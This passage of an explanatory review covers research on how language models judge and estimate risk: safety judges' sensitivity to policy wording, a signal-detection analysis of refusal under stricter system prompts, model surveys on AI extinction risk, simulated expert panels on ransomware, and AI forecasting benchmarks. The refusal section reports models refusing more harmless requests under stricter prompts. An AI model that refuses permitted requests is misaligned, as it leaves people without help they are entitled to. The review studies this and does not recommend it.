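All but one of the 516 changes in the last column went from unsafe to safe, as they should when a policy becomes more lenient. The four smaller judges sometimes change their verdicts when only the wording changes, but they clearly respond to what the rules require. Even DeepSeek, the most sensitive to moved exceptions, changed its verdict far more often when the policy became more lenient. Weng and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that judges respond with comparable strength to real changes in the rules and to meaningless rewording.

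GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the test, showed no extra changes after equivalent rewording. The researchers still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changes occurred in clear-cut cases after an equivalent rewording. Random changes would produce a share of roughly 30%, since half of the sampled cases with clarity ratings were clear-cut and three of the five kinds of rewording were equivalent.

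Official-looking details unrelated to the rules, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. Most of these changes were from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the details made the policy look stricter. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest figure, but it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the question stayed the same, so much of its apparent reaction could be ordinary variation.

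A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. In one example, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. Under the original policy, the judge rated the refusal unsafe every time, but it switched to safe after the researchers moved an irrelevant exception. The researchers count the change as a failure, but the new verdict looks like the better one.

The results also depended on the policy. Of the four small judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewordings of the main policy, but the most affected when the researchers used a different policy. Real policies can have hundreds of clauses, but the researchers did not test any that long.

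The comparison between strict and lenient policies is the most informative part for someone who wants to know how dangerous an agent's behaviour is. The agent's actions, and any harm they could cause, were identical in both versions, yet the verdict changed in a third to more than two-thirds of cases. A judge should change its verdict when the policy changes, but this means that "unsafe" describes whether the behaviour is acceptable under a particular policy, not how likely it is to cause harm.

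### Telling requests apart and being readier to refuse

Developers can also put written rules in a system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's messages. A stricter system prompt may make a model refuse more harmful requests. This could be because the model recognises them better, or because it refuses more requests of all kinds.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these explanations with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. It needs two numbers, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses (H) and the share of harmless requests that it refuses by mistake (FA). From these it calculates discriminability, written d′, and the response criterion, written c:

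d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests under three different system prompts:

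| System prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Stricter | 93 | 31 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 93 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

With the stricter prompt, the model refuses nine more harmful requests but also 15 more harmless ones, so it hasn't become any better at telling them apart. A developer who counted only refusals of harmful requests would see the same improvement under both new prompts.

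Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with system prompts that prioritized different behaviors, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each kind of prompt at three levels of detail. The test requests came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look sensitive.

Every model refused more readily under prompts that prioritized refusing (average c = 0.30) than under prompts that prioritized answering (0.55). The kind of prompt also affected d′, but less strongly and less consistently across models. Average d′ was highest under the answer prompts, at 2.46, and lowest under the prompts that told models to rely on evidence, at 2.25.

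More detailed instructions had a similar effect. The average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones, and to 0.36 when the explicit prompts included a rule for uncertain cases. The average d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A model with these average values would refuse about 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones under the vague prompts, and about 80% and 5.8% under the most detailed prompts. Many developers may prefer the second result, even though the model has hardly improved at telling the requests apart.

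The results for the newest models are much less certain. The ten open models each received 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 because of the cost. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies. A human who checked 105 replies from the three large models agreed with the final classification for 69% of them.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's measure, d′, counts any response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse. A model that answers a dangerous question with safe advice therefore gets a lower d′ than one that refuses, even if both recognised the danger. For this reason, they say that d′ describes refusal behaviour and doesn't directly measure whether a model recognises harmful requests.

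The harmful and harmless categories are labels assigned by the test sets' creators. A high d′ shows that a model's refusals agree with those labels, not that the model knows how often answering such requests leads to harm. To test knowledge of risk, researchers would have to replace the labels with recorded rates of harm.

### An invented substance in four versions

A cleaner experiment would vary the harm rate and the label separately. Researchers could invent a substance and tell the model that it causes either 1 or 100 deaths per million uses, and that it is either legal or banned. An invented substance has no record or reputation that the model could have learned, so any difference between the answers must come from the description.

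To make the rate reliable, the description could report 50 million recorded uses, with 50 deaths in one version and 5,000 in the other. It should state that the records come from people using the substance under its current legal status, so that the model doesn't need to adjust the rate for changes after a ban.

If the researchers asked only for the number of deaths per million uses, the model could copy the figure from the description. They would learn more by also asking it to rate the risk of death from one use on a scale from 1 to 10. The numbers below are invented, but they show the patterns that different ways of judging would produce:

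| How the model judges | 1 death, legal | 1 death, banned | 100 deaths, legal | 100 deaths, banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rate only | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| By the label only | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| By both, added together | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| By the rate, unless the substance is banned | 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The effect of the label is the average difference in rating between banned and legal substances with the same death rate. In the row where the model adds the effects of the label and the death rate, the label raises the rating by 2 points and the higher death rate raises it by 4. In the last row, a ban raises the rating by 6 points when the death rate is low and by 2 when it is high. This pattern would show that the death rate has no effect on the model's rating once a substance is labeled "banned".

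The researchers could also ask which of two substances is more likely to kill someone who uses it once, the legal one with 100 deaths per million uses or the banned one with 1. This question has a correct answer, so no one has to interpret a rating such as 6 out of 10.

Learned perception is harder to rule out. People often write about banned substances as dangerous, so the word "banned" could raise the rating even if the model gave no weight to the law. Researchers could add a version in which the government banned the substance because of a trade dispute. If the rating was high for an unexplained ban but fell for the trade-dispute ban, the model was probably treating the ban as evidence of harm. If the rating stayed high, the word alone may have raised it.

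Versions without a death rate would show whether the model uses labels sensibly. It should rate a banned substance as riskier when the label is its only information, but not when it is also given the death rate. The experiment that gave GPT-4o mini a neighbourhood's crime percentile tested for stereotypes in the same way. Weng and colleagues also kept the agents' behaviour fixed while changing the policy, but didn't vary how much harm the behaviour caused.

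Researchers would need to record refusals separately from ratings. A model might correctly rate the legal and banned versions as equally risky, then refuse to advise anyone on how to take the banned one, and that refusal could also be correct. Researchers could also run the experiment on both a base model and its instruction-tuned version to see whether tuning introduced any effect of the label.

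## Surveys of models on risks that have no frequency record

In the experiment with an invented substance, researchers can include a death rate in the question, but some dangers have no recorded rate. For example, AI has never caused human extinction, and no one would survive to record it if it did. Without a direct base rate, anyone estimating the probability of such an event must rely on an analogy, a causal model or other people's opinions.

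Estimating a risk by analogy means using the rate of something similar, and the result can depend almost entirely on which analogy is chosen. An estimate based on the years without an occurrence also depends on when the count starts. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a first occurrence next year at 1 in n + 2, where n is the number of years without one. That chance is about 1 in 72 if the count starts in 1956, the year of the workshop that founded AI research, and about 1 in 6 if it starts with the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022.

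To build a causal model, an analyst splits the event into steps, estimates the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies those chances. Small disagreements about each step can become a large disagreement about the total. If a catastrophe needs ten steps, an 80% chance for each gives a total of 11%, while a 90% chance for each gives 35%.

Opinions vary widely too. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question before the event began, with a mean of 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend and answered more than two years after the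 researchers, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

A language model could use any of these methods. Repeating an opinion takes the least work, since people have published so many.

### One question for 241 models

In November 2026, Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The models had no web access. Each gave a probability, a range it was 90% confident contained the right probability, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Many models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, so Kauk asked five times at each available setting and averaged the five answers.

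| | AI researchers (1,321) | Language models (241) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 23.0 | 4.6 |

Averaging slightly exaggerates how alike the models are compared with the researchers, who each answered only once. Kauk's reliability figures imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for single model answers, still far below the researchers' 23.

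The question sets no time limit, so respondents thinking of this century and those thinking of the whole future can give different numbers without disagreeing. The 10% is therefore not a risk per year or per century. The question also combines extinction with a permanent loss of power that people might survive.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for models priced at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough measure of capability.

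Release date made no clear difference to the estimate, but newer models agreed more closely with each other. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for later ones. Newer models also gave higher upper limits for their ranges.

Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate either, but it widened the range. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper limit was 1.5 points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher with maximum reasoning.

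The models also agreed on the cause. In 88% of answers at the default settings, they chose losing control of AI rather than competition, accidents in organisations or deliberate misuse.

### Echo or judgement

Kauk suggests that the answers reflect an average of what people have written, which developers then shaped through further training, and he thinks they are unlikely to be independent judgements. This would explain why the models differ so little on a question that divides people.

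As evidence, Kauk notes that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, researchers, experts or forecasters. This figure comes from a keyword count, so it is only a rough guide. An explanation containing the phrase "researchers are working on the problem" counts even though it cites nobody's estimate. A model can also draw on a published survey without mentioning it, and he did not analyse the longer reasoning that some models produced before answering.

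He also points to two patterns that averaging doesn't obviously explain. Expensive models gave higher estimates, and models gave wider ranges after long reasoning. If the models only repeated a common figure, neither price nor reasoning should matter much.

Both patterns have other possible explanations. An expensive model may have absorbed more of the specialist writing on AI risk, or its developer may have trained it to take the subject more seriously. The statistical analysis accounts for differences between developers, which weakens the second explanation without ruling it out. A model that reasons for longer may list more ways its estimate could be wrong, which could widen its range on any subject.

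The release-date result also counts against the idea that more capable models identify a danger that weaker ones miss. Models at a given price have become much more capable since 2023, so if capability raised the estimate, newer models should give higher estimates than older ones at the same price. The survey found no clear sign of this, though it can't exclude a small rise.

Kauk asked only about AI. Comparison questions about asteroid impacts or plane crashes would help, because if expensive models also gave higher probabilities for those, their answers about AI would look like part of a general tendency. Kauk proposes testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training text, and whether they change with the question's wording or language.

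Researchers could run an easier test by adding an invented survey to the question, with a median estimate of 1% in one version and 40% in another. They could then compare its effect with that of new technical evidence, such as a method that makes AI systems easier to control. A model whose estimate changed a lot with the survey and hardly at all with the evidence would be following opinion.

### How a Delphi panel works

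Safety engineers also use opinions when a risk has no frequency record, but they collect those opinions more carefully than a survey does. The research institute RAND developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s.

A group of experts receives the same briefing, and each expert writes down an estimate with reasons, without consulting the others. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, including those behind unusual estimates. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. Anonymity makes it harder for senior experts to sway the others by rank.

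Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts the procedure to harm from AI, for which data are scarce. In this version, the experts discuss their first estimates as a group before revising them. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value falls in that range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

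People who understand both AI and cybersecurity are scarce too, so the researchers also have a language model play several experts with different backgrounds, and they average the answers.

### Simulated experts on a ransomware attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they calculated the expected damage per year as:

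number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

The researchers then asked how each part would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given hacking task and every easier one. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, so harder tasks represented more capable systems.

Nine human experts estimated these effects for one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, in which criminals lock the company's files and demand payment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made the same estimates in the roles of five security experts. The simulated experts answered only once, because a second round had made little difference in early trials. They therefore received no feedback, although feedback is the main feature of a Delphi study.

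The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of the attack succeeds, were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the estimates for the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

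The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues say this could be real agreement or a sign that the five roles were too similar.

In the simulated estimates, total risk also sometimes fell as the tasks got harder. This is illogical, because a system that can solve a harder task can also solve all the easier ones, so it should be at least as dangerous. Total risk rose steadily in the human estimates.

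Murray and colleagues offer several explanations. The language model may have reacted to how closely a task resembled the attack, or it may have judged the difficulty of the tasks better than the official ranking did. The human experts also saw all the tasks at once, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising numbers. The experts' smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that they understood the risk better than the model did.

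In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI makes attacks less harmful overall. Part of the reason was their written view that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest came from the width of their ranges. For quantities, the researchers calculate an average from the limits of the range and the most likely value:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

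Suppose the low, most likely and high estimates of the number of attackers without AI are 1, 10 and 100, with a weighted average of 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will help attackers slightly might answer 5, 11 and 20, with a weighted average of 11.5. The most likely value has gone up, but the average has halved because the expert left out the unlikely high values. A decision-maker who saw only the average would conclude that AI had reduced the danger.

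The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. This caution matters most for the eight scenarios in which the estimates of AI's effect came only from simulated experts, though a human expert reviewed those estimates for implausible values.

### Questions with known answers

The effect of a future AI system on ransomware is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on related questions with known answers. They took published results from three sets of cybersecurity tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the rest. Typically, the panel had to estimate what share of the tasks a particular AI system had solved.

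With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panels' estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points when guessing the average of the other systems. The simulated experts estimated their own uncertainty less well, and their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

The panels relied heavily on what the language models had learned about which AI systems are strong. When the researchers hid the systems' names and the description of the tasks, the correlation between estimates and true results fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one set of tasks and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. Guesswork is likely to produce a negative correlation here, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the scores that remain. Restoring the systems' names brought back most of the accuracy, while restoring only the task description hardly helped.

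The hidden results might also have been in a model's training data. Two of the three task sets were released after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, so their results could not have been included. The third set, Cybench, was older, and Lorenz and Fritz checked it in two ways.

Two tests showed that memory explains little of the panels' accuracy. In the first, the researchers asked the models to recall each system's Cybench score without any other information. GPT-5.1 was wrong by 18.9 points on average and Claude by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when the models could see the other scores. The second test included only systems whose scores appeared after each model's training data ended. Errors rose slightly, from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Claude, but these differences were within the range of chance.

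These tests are easier than most risk questions because the panel sees many results from the same set of tasks and has to estimate one more. There are no similar results to work from when estimating the risk of human extinction.

### The task on which people and models differed most

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. The human panels came from a March 2025 study in which Malcolm Murray and others asked two groups of experts how likely attackers would be to develop a piece of malware with help from increasingly capable AI systems. That study appeared after both language models' training data ended.

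GPT-5.1 differed from the first human group by 5.0 points on average, and Claude differed from that group by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points.

People and language models differed most on a task called "Unbreakable". Assuming an AI system could solve it, the human groups estimated the attackers' chance of success at 30% to 39%, while the simulated panels estimated 51% to 61%. The study ranked tasks by the fastest human team's solving time, but the experts had pointed out that Unbreakable took longer than its technical difficulty justified. The simulated panels may have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty, much as a model might treat a policy label as a sign of danger.

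The researchers then repeated the ransomware study with new simulated panels. (Fritz is also one of the authors of the original.) The panels were again close to the human experts on probabilities, but not on quantities. These were the median estimates for an AI system that can solve even the hardest task:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
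| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (the product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Switching between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes the total by a factor of about 19. Opus 4.1 gave much higher quantities than the human experts, whereas Sonnet 4.5 gave lower ones in the original study, so a user can't correct the simulated estimates by always raising or always lowering them.

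### A correct answer that the feedback removed

One quantity estimated in the ransomware study was the size of the ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000, the intended starting point. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average across all victims.

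In the Claude panel, one simulated expert answered the question as intended, with an estimate of $575,000. The facilitator, also a language model, reported that the panel's average was $254,000 and that one estimate was notably higher. The expert then lowered its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and wrote that the others might have mixed two different quantities, which they had.

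The Claude panel's answers were closer together after the feedback, but the only correct one was no longer among them. Human panels can also lose a correct answer this way, which is why facilitators ask outliers for their reasons. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

Rerunning the panel like this takes little effort, and it can expose an ambiguous question before anyone acts on the answer. It also lets researchers add new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz used a GPT-5.1 panel to repeat a 2019 expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then added observations from after 2018. The panel's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. The new evidence clearly affected the estimates, but no one yet knows whether they changed by the right amount.

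### Why agreement with experts is not accuracy

When simulated experts match human experts, they reproduce an opinion, and for most of these risks no one can yet say whether that opinion is right. The two human groups in the malware study disagreed by 16.6 points, so at least one must have been well off the truth. GPT-5.1 matched the first group closely, so it inevitably matched the second less well.

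The ransomware study also had few human experts. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine took part. Murray and colleagues note that all the experts' estimates could be far from the true value. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure in the briefing.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report a concern from a workshop of 22 specialists that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate against. Replacing the experts with language models doesn't supply the missing data.

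If a model's training data ends before the experts' answers were published, the model could not have copied them, but it may have read the same reports and articles as the experts. If those sources exaggerate a danger, the model and the experts will both exaggerate it, and their estimates will agree even though both are too high.

Researchers can score forecasts of ordinary events against outcomes, but they can't score a single extinction probability this way. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, that result is compatible with both a 1% estimate and a 50% estimate.

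### Why 241 models are not 241 witnesses

Agreement between many estimates is strong evidence only when their errors are independent. If 241 people measure a room with their own tape measures, averaging the results tends to cancel out their errors. Averaging can't correct the error from a stretched tape that they all share, however closely their measurements agree.

Statisticians can express this as the number of independent estimates that would be just as informative. For n equally good estimates whose errors all have the same correlation r with each other, that number is:

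n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If their errors are uncorrelated, 241 models provide as much information as 241 independent estimates. That falls to about ten estimates if the errors have a correlation of 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5, and at either level adding more models makes almost no difference.

Nobody can measure this correlation for extinction risk, because that would require knowing the true probability. But language models share much of their training text, and many of the 241 models are versions of one another from the same developers. A shared source would produce a narrow spread like the one in Kauk's survey. The spread also reflects only the errors on which the models differ, so an error they all share would not affect it.

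The experts in a simulated panel are even less independent. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one language model five different roles in the repeated ransomware study, the estimates differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round and by 0.5 points after feedback. When different models played the same role, the estimates differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after feedback. Five roles on one model are closer to one opinion than to five. The researchers recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between language models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

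Agreement between estimates is stronger evidence when they come from different methods. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when risk calculations with different assumptions give similar results, and that disagreement can reveal which assumption matters most. For ransomware, one calculation might start from insurance claims and another from the steps of an attack. Even if their totals differed widely, both might show that the same defence would prevent the most damage, which could be enough for a company to choose which defence to buy.

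## Predictions scored against outcomes: forecasting and patient risk

Simulated and human experts can agree about a danger and both be wrong. Researchers can also test a model by collecting its probabilities in advance and scoring them against what happens, such as whether an outbreak spreads beyond the ship where it began or whether a patient dies in hospital. This works for many dangers that have no published rate.

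This test is strongest when the events happen after the model's training data ends, because the model can't have memorised the answers. For this reason, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says that ForecastBench, an ongoing test on future events, carries no risk of contamination.

Backtests, which ask a model about events that are already over, provide weaker evidence. Researchers try to keep the answers from the model, but a web search may still return an article written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, does not accept any backtest as proof that AI matches the best human forecasters. One well-known result, based on 177 questions, did not hold up in an informal check on a different set of questions.

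Hospital studies also use past cases. But hospitals don't publish individual patients' records, so a model's training data is unlikely to show which patients died.

### The Brier score and the mark to beat

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

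Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses the score because forecasters expect their best result when they state the probability they believe.

Suppose an event happens in 10% of cases. Someone who always says 10% is off by 0.9 in one case out of ten and by 0.1 in the other nine, for a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. Someone who always says 30% scores 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09, or 0.13. In general, anyone who gives every case the same probability p scores

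b × (1 − b) + (p − b)²

where b is the base rate. The second term is the penalty for getting the base rate wrong.

The score to beat for these events is therefore 0.09, not the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A model that scored 0.12 would look skilful against 0.25 but would have done worse than someone who forecast the base rate every time.

As in Plečko and colleagues' benchmark, a model can rank cases correctly and still fail to meet this mark. Suppose half the cases have a true risk of 2% and the other half 18%. A model that gives those numbers scores 0.084, but one that doubles them, to 4% and 36%, scores 0.100.

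The score also depends on the base rate, so scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. *CURA* (2026) tested BioGPT, a medical language model, on hospital notes. An ensemble based on it scored 0.029 for death within 7 days and 0.060 for death within 30 days, although it ranked patients slightly better on the second task. The 30-day score is worse because more patients die in a month than in a week, which makes the base rate higher.

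The Brier score is almost useless for very rare harms. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, a correct estimate scores on average only one ten-billionth better than an estimate of zero.

### Bare models and forecasting systems

A bare model answers using only its training and the question. A forecasting system is a program that uses one or more models, gathers evidence and combines several forecasts. For example, the company Cassi AI built a system that writes sub-questions and search queries, filters the results by relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

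In early 2024, bare models could hardly forecast. The best simple prompt in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) scored 0.246, barely better than always saying 50%. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that on ForecastBench's first questions, later in 2024, the best model scored 0.136, or 0.122 when it could see a crowd forecast. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, scored 0.096.

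By July 2026 the best systems had likely caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the benchmark, found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

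The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the models made theirs two years later, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with human forecasts frozen in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the result, but the institute concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

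Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and with each of these the forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. This lets a model do well by repeating other people's opinion. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, worked out what copying would earn. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which higher is better and always saying 50% gives 50 points. These were the results on market questions in August 2026:

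| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own bare models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Bare models that were given the price would have scored better by copying it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 scored significantly worse than the price. None was demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

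The other half of the benchmark's questions come from databases of things such as prices, economic figures and armed conflicts. A forecaster can look up how often such a series has risen in the past, so answering these questions is more like estimating a risk from records. AI systems reached the superforecasters' level on these questions in May 2026, two months before an AI system first ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage on the database questions because they are well suited to looking up data and establishing base rates.

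### The 2026 tournaments

In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, 173 bots predicted events due to resolve between January and May. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions at the same time, and the bots had no access to their forecasts. Metaculus combined the best bots into one team and the professionals into another. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). A year earlier, the bot team scored −20.03.

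Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, a difference that the combined forecasts hid. The professionals also did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions they won.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, said he had spent less than 150 hours on it.

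| Test | AI forecasts | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Results to July 2026 | Superforecasters, July 2024 | About equal |
| Metaculus spring tournament | January to April 2026 | Ten professionals, same period | Bot team slightly behind, within the range of chance |
| Metaculus Cup | Summer 2026 | Public entrants, same period | AI first, second and fifth |

The cup is the weakest evidence of the three, because its human entrants weren't necessarily the best available and winning against hundreds of entrants takes some luck. Its questions covered only about four months, and nobody has yet properly tested the new systems on events several years away.

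These results don't carry over to an ordinary chatbot. Metaculus also enters many models with one standard prompt and a summary of the news, and in spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten. One such bot, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd among 1,130 human entrants in that season's cup. That rank is less impressive than it sounds, because only 54 of those people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot would have come 33rd among them too.

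*AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that simple setups lag behind a good full system by about nine months of progress in the models themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates the lag at about six months.

### Asking for the base rate first

Ren and colleagues found that models often rank cases correctly but get the base rate wrong, so instructing them to start from the base rate might help. Human forecasters call this taking the outside view. They first ask how often similar things have happened, then adjust for the specific case.

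Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a base-rate instruction along with 36 others in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability. The base-rate version also asked for the historical frequency of similar events and told the model to adjust from there.

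| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Reason from frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so the base-rate instruction improved accuracy by about 5%. The improvement wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of prompts. With 37 instructions, one or two effects of that size would be likely by chance. In a second experiment that added the early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, no prompt reliably improved accuracy.

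The instruction to use Bayesian reasoning clearly made the forecasts worse. It also made them more extreme: they were 19.9 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 for the control. The models may have treated weak evidence as strong, and the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily.

Tournament surveys give no firmer support. Among prize-winning bots in autumn 2025, those whose makers reported calculating base rates rigorously tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. In spring 2026 the correlation was 0.02 across 41 bots, according to Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?*. Both surveys were observational, and bots that calculate base rates may differ from the others in many other ways.

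Developers still include a base-rate step. The winning bot of mid-2025 wrote separate outside-view and inside-view forecasts (Wilson and johnbash, *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*). *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) and *AlphaBet* (2026) instruct their models to set a base rate before looking at the details, so that a vivid story doesn't dominate the forecast.

The effect may be weak partly because the instruction doesn't supply the base rate itself. A model without search has to recall or guess it, and starting from a wrong guess won't help much. A system with search can look it up. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that the main advantage of AI forecasters is having the time to ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates, though its author works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems. If the best systems already do this, an extra instruction would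 change little.

### Ranking patients by risk

Hospitals keep detailed records of which patients died or were readmitted, so they offer far more outcomes than a forecasting tournament. They also have established risk scores to compare a model with. The APACHE scores, for example, estimate an intensive care patient's risk of death from a fixed set of measurements.

Some models rank patients' risk well. On the hospital notes in *CURA*, BioGPT's ranking accuracy (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.856 for death within 7 days and 0.869 for death within 30 days, but only 0.632 for death in hospital. As with the census questions, success on one outcome doesn't reliably predict success on a similar-sounding one.

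*Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025) used a larger sample of 42,440 patients, of whom 22.3% returned to hospital within 30 days. Its models learned from coded health records instead of ordinary text, so they couldn't have picked up perceptions of risk from newspapers or textbooks. The smallest model reached a ranking accuracy of 0.68 and the best reached 0.75. Accuracy barely improved beyond 9 million parameters, perhaps because much of what causes readmission isn't in the records.

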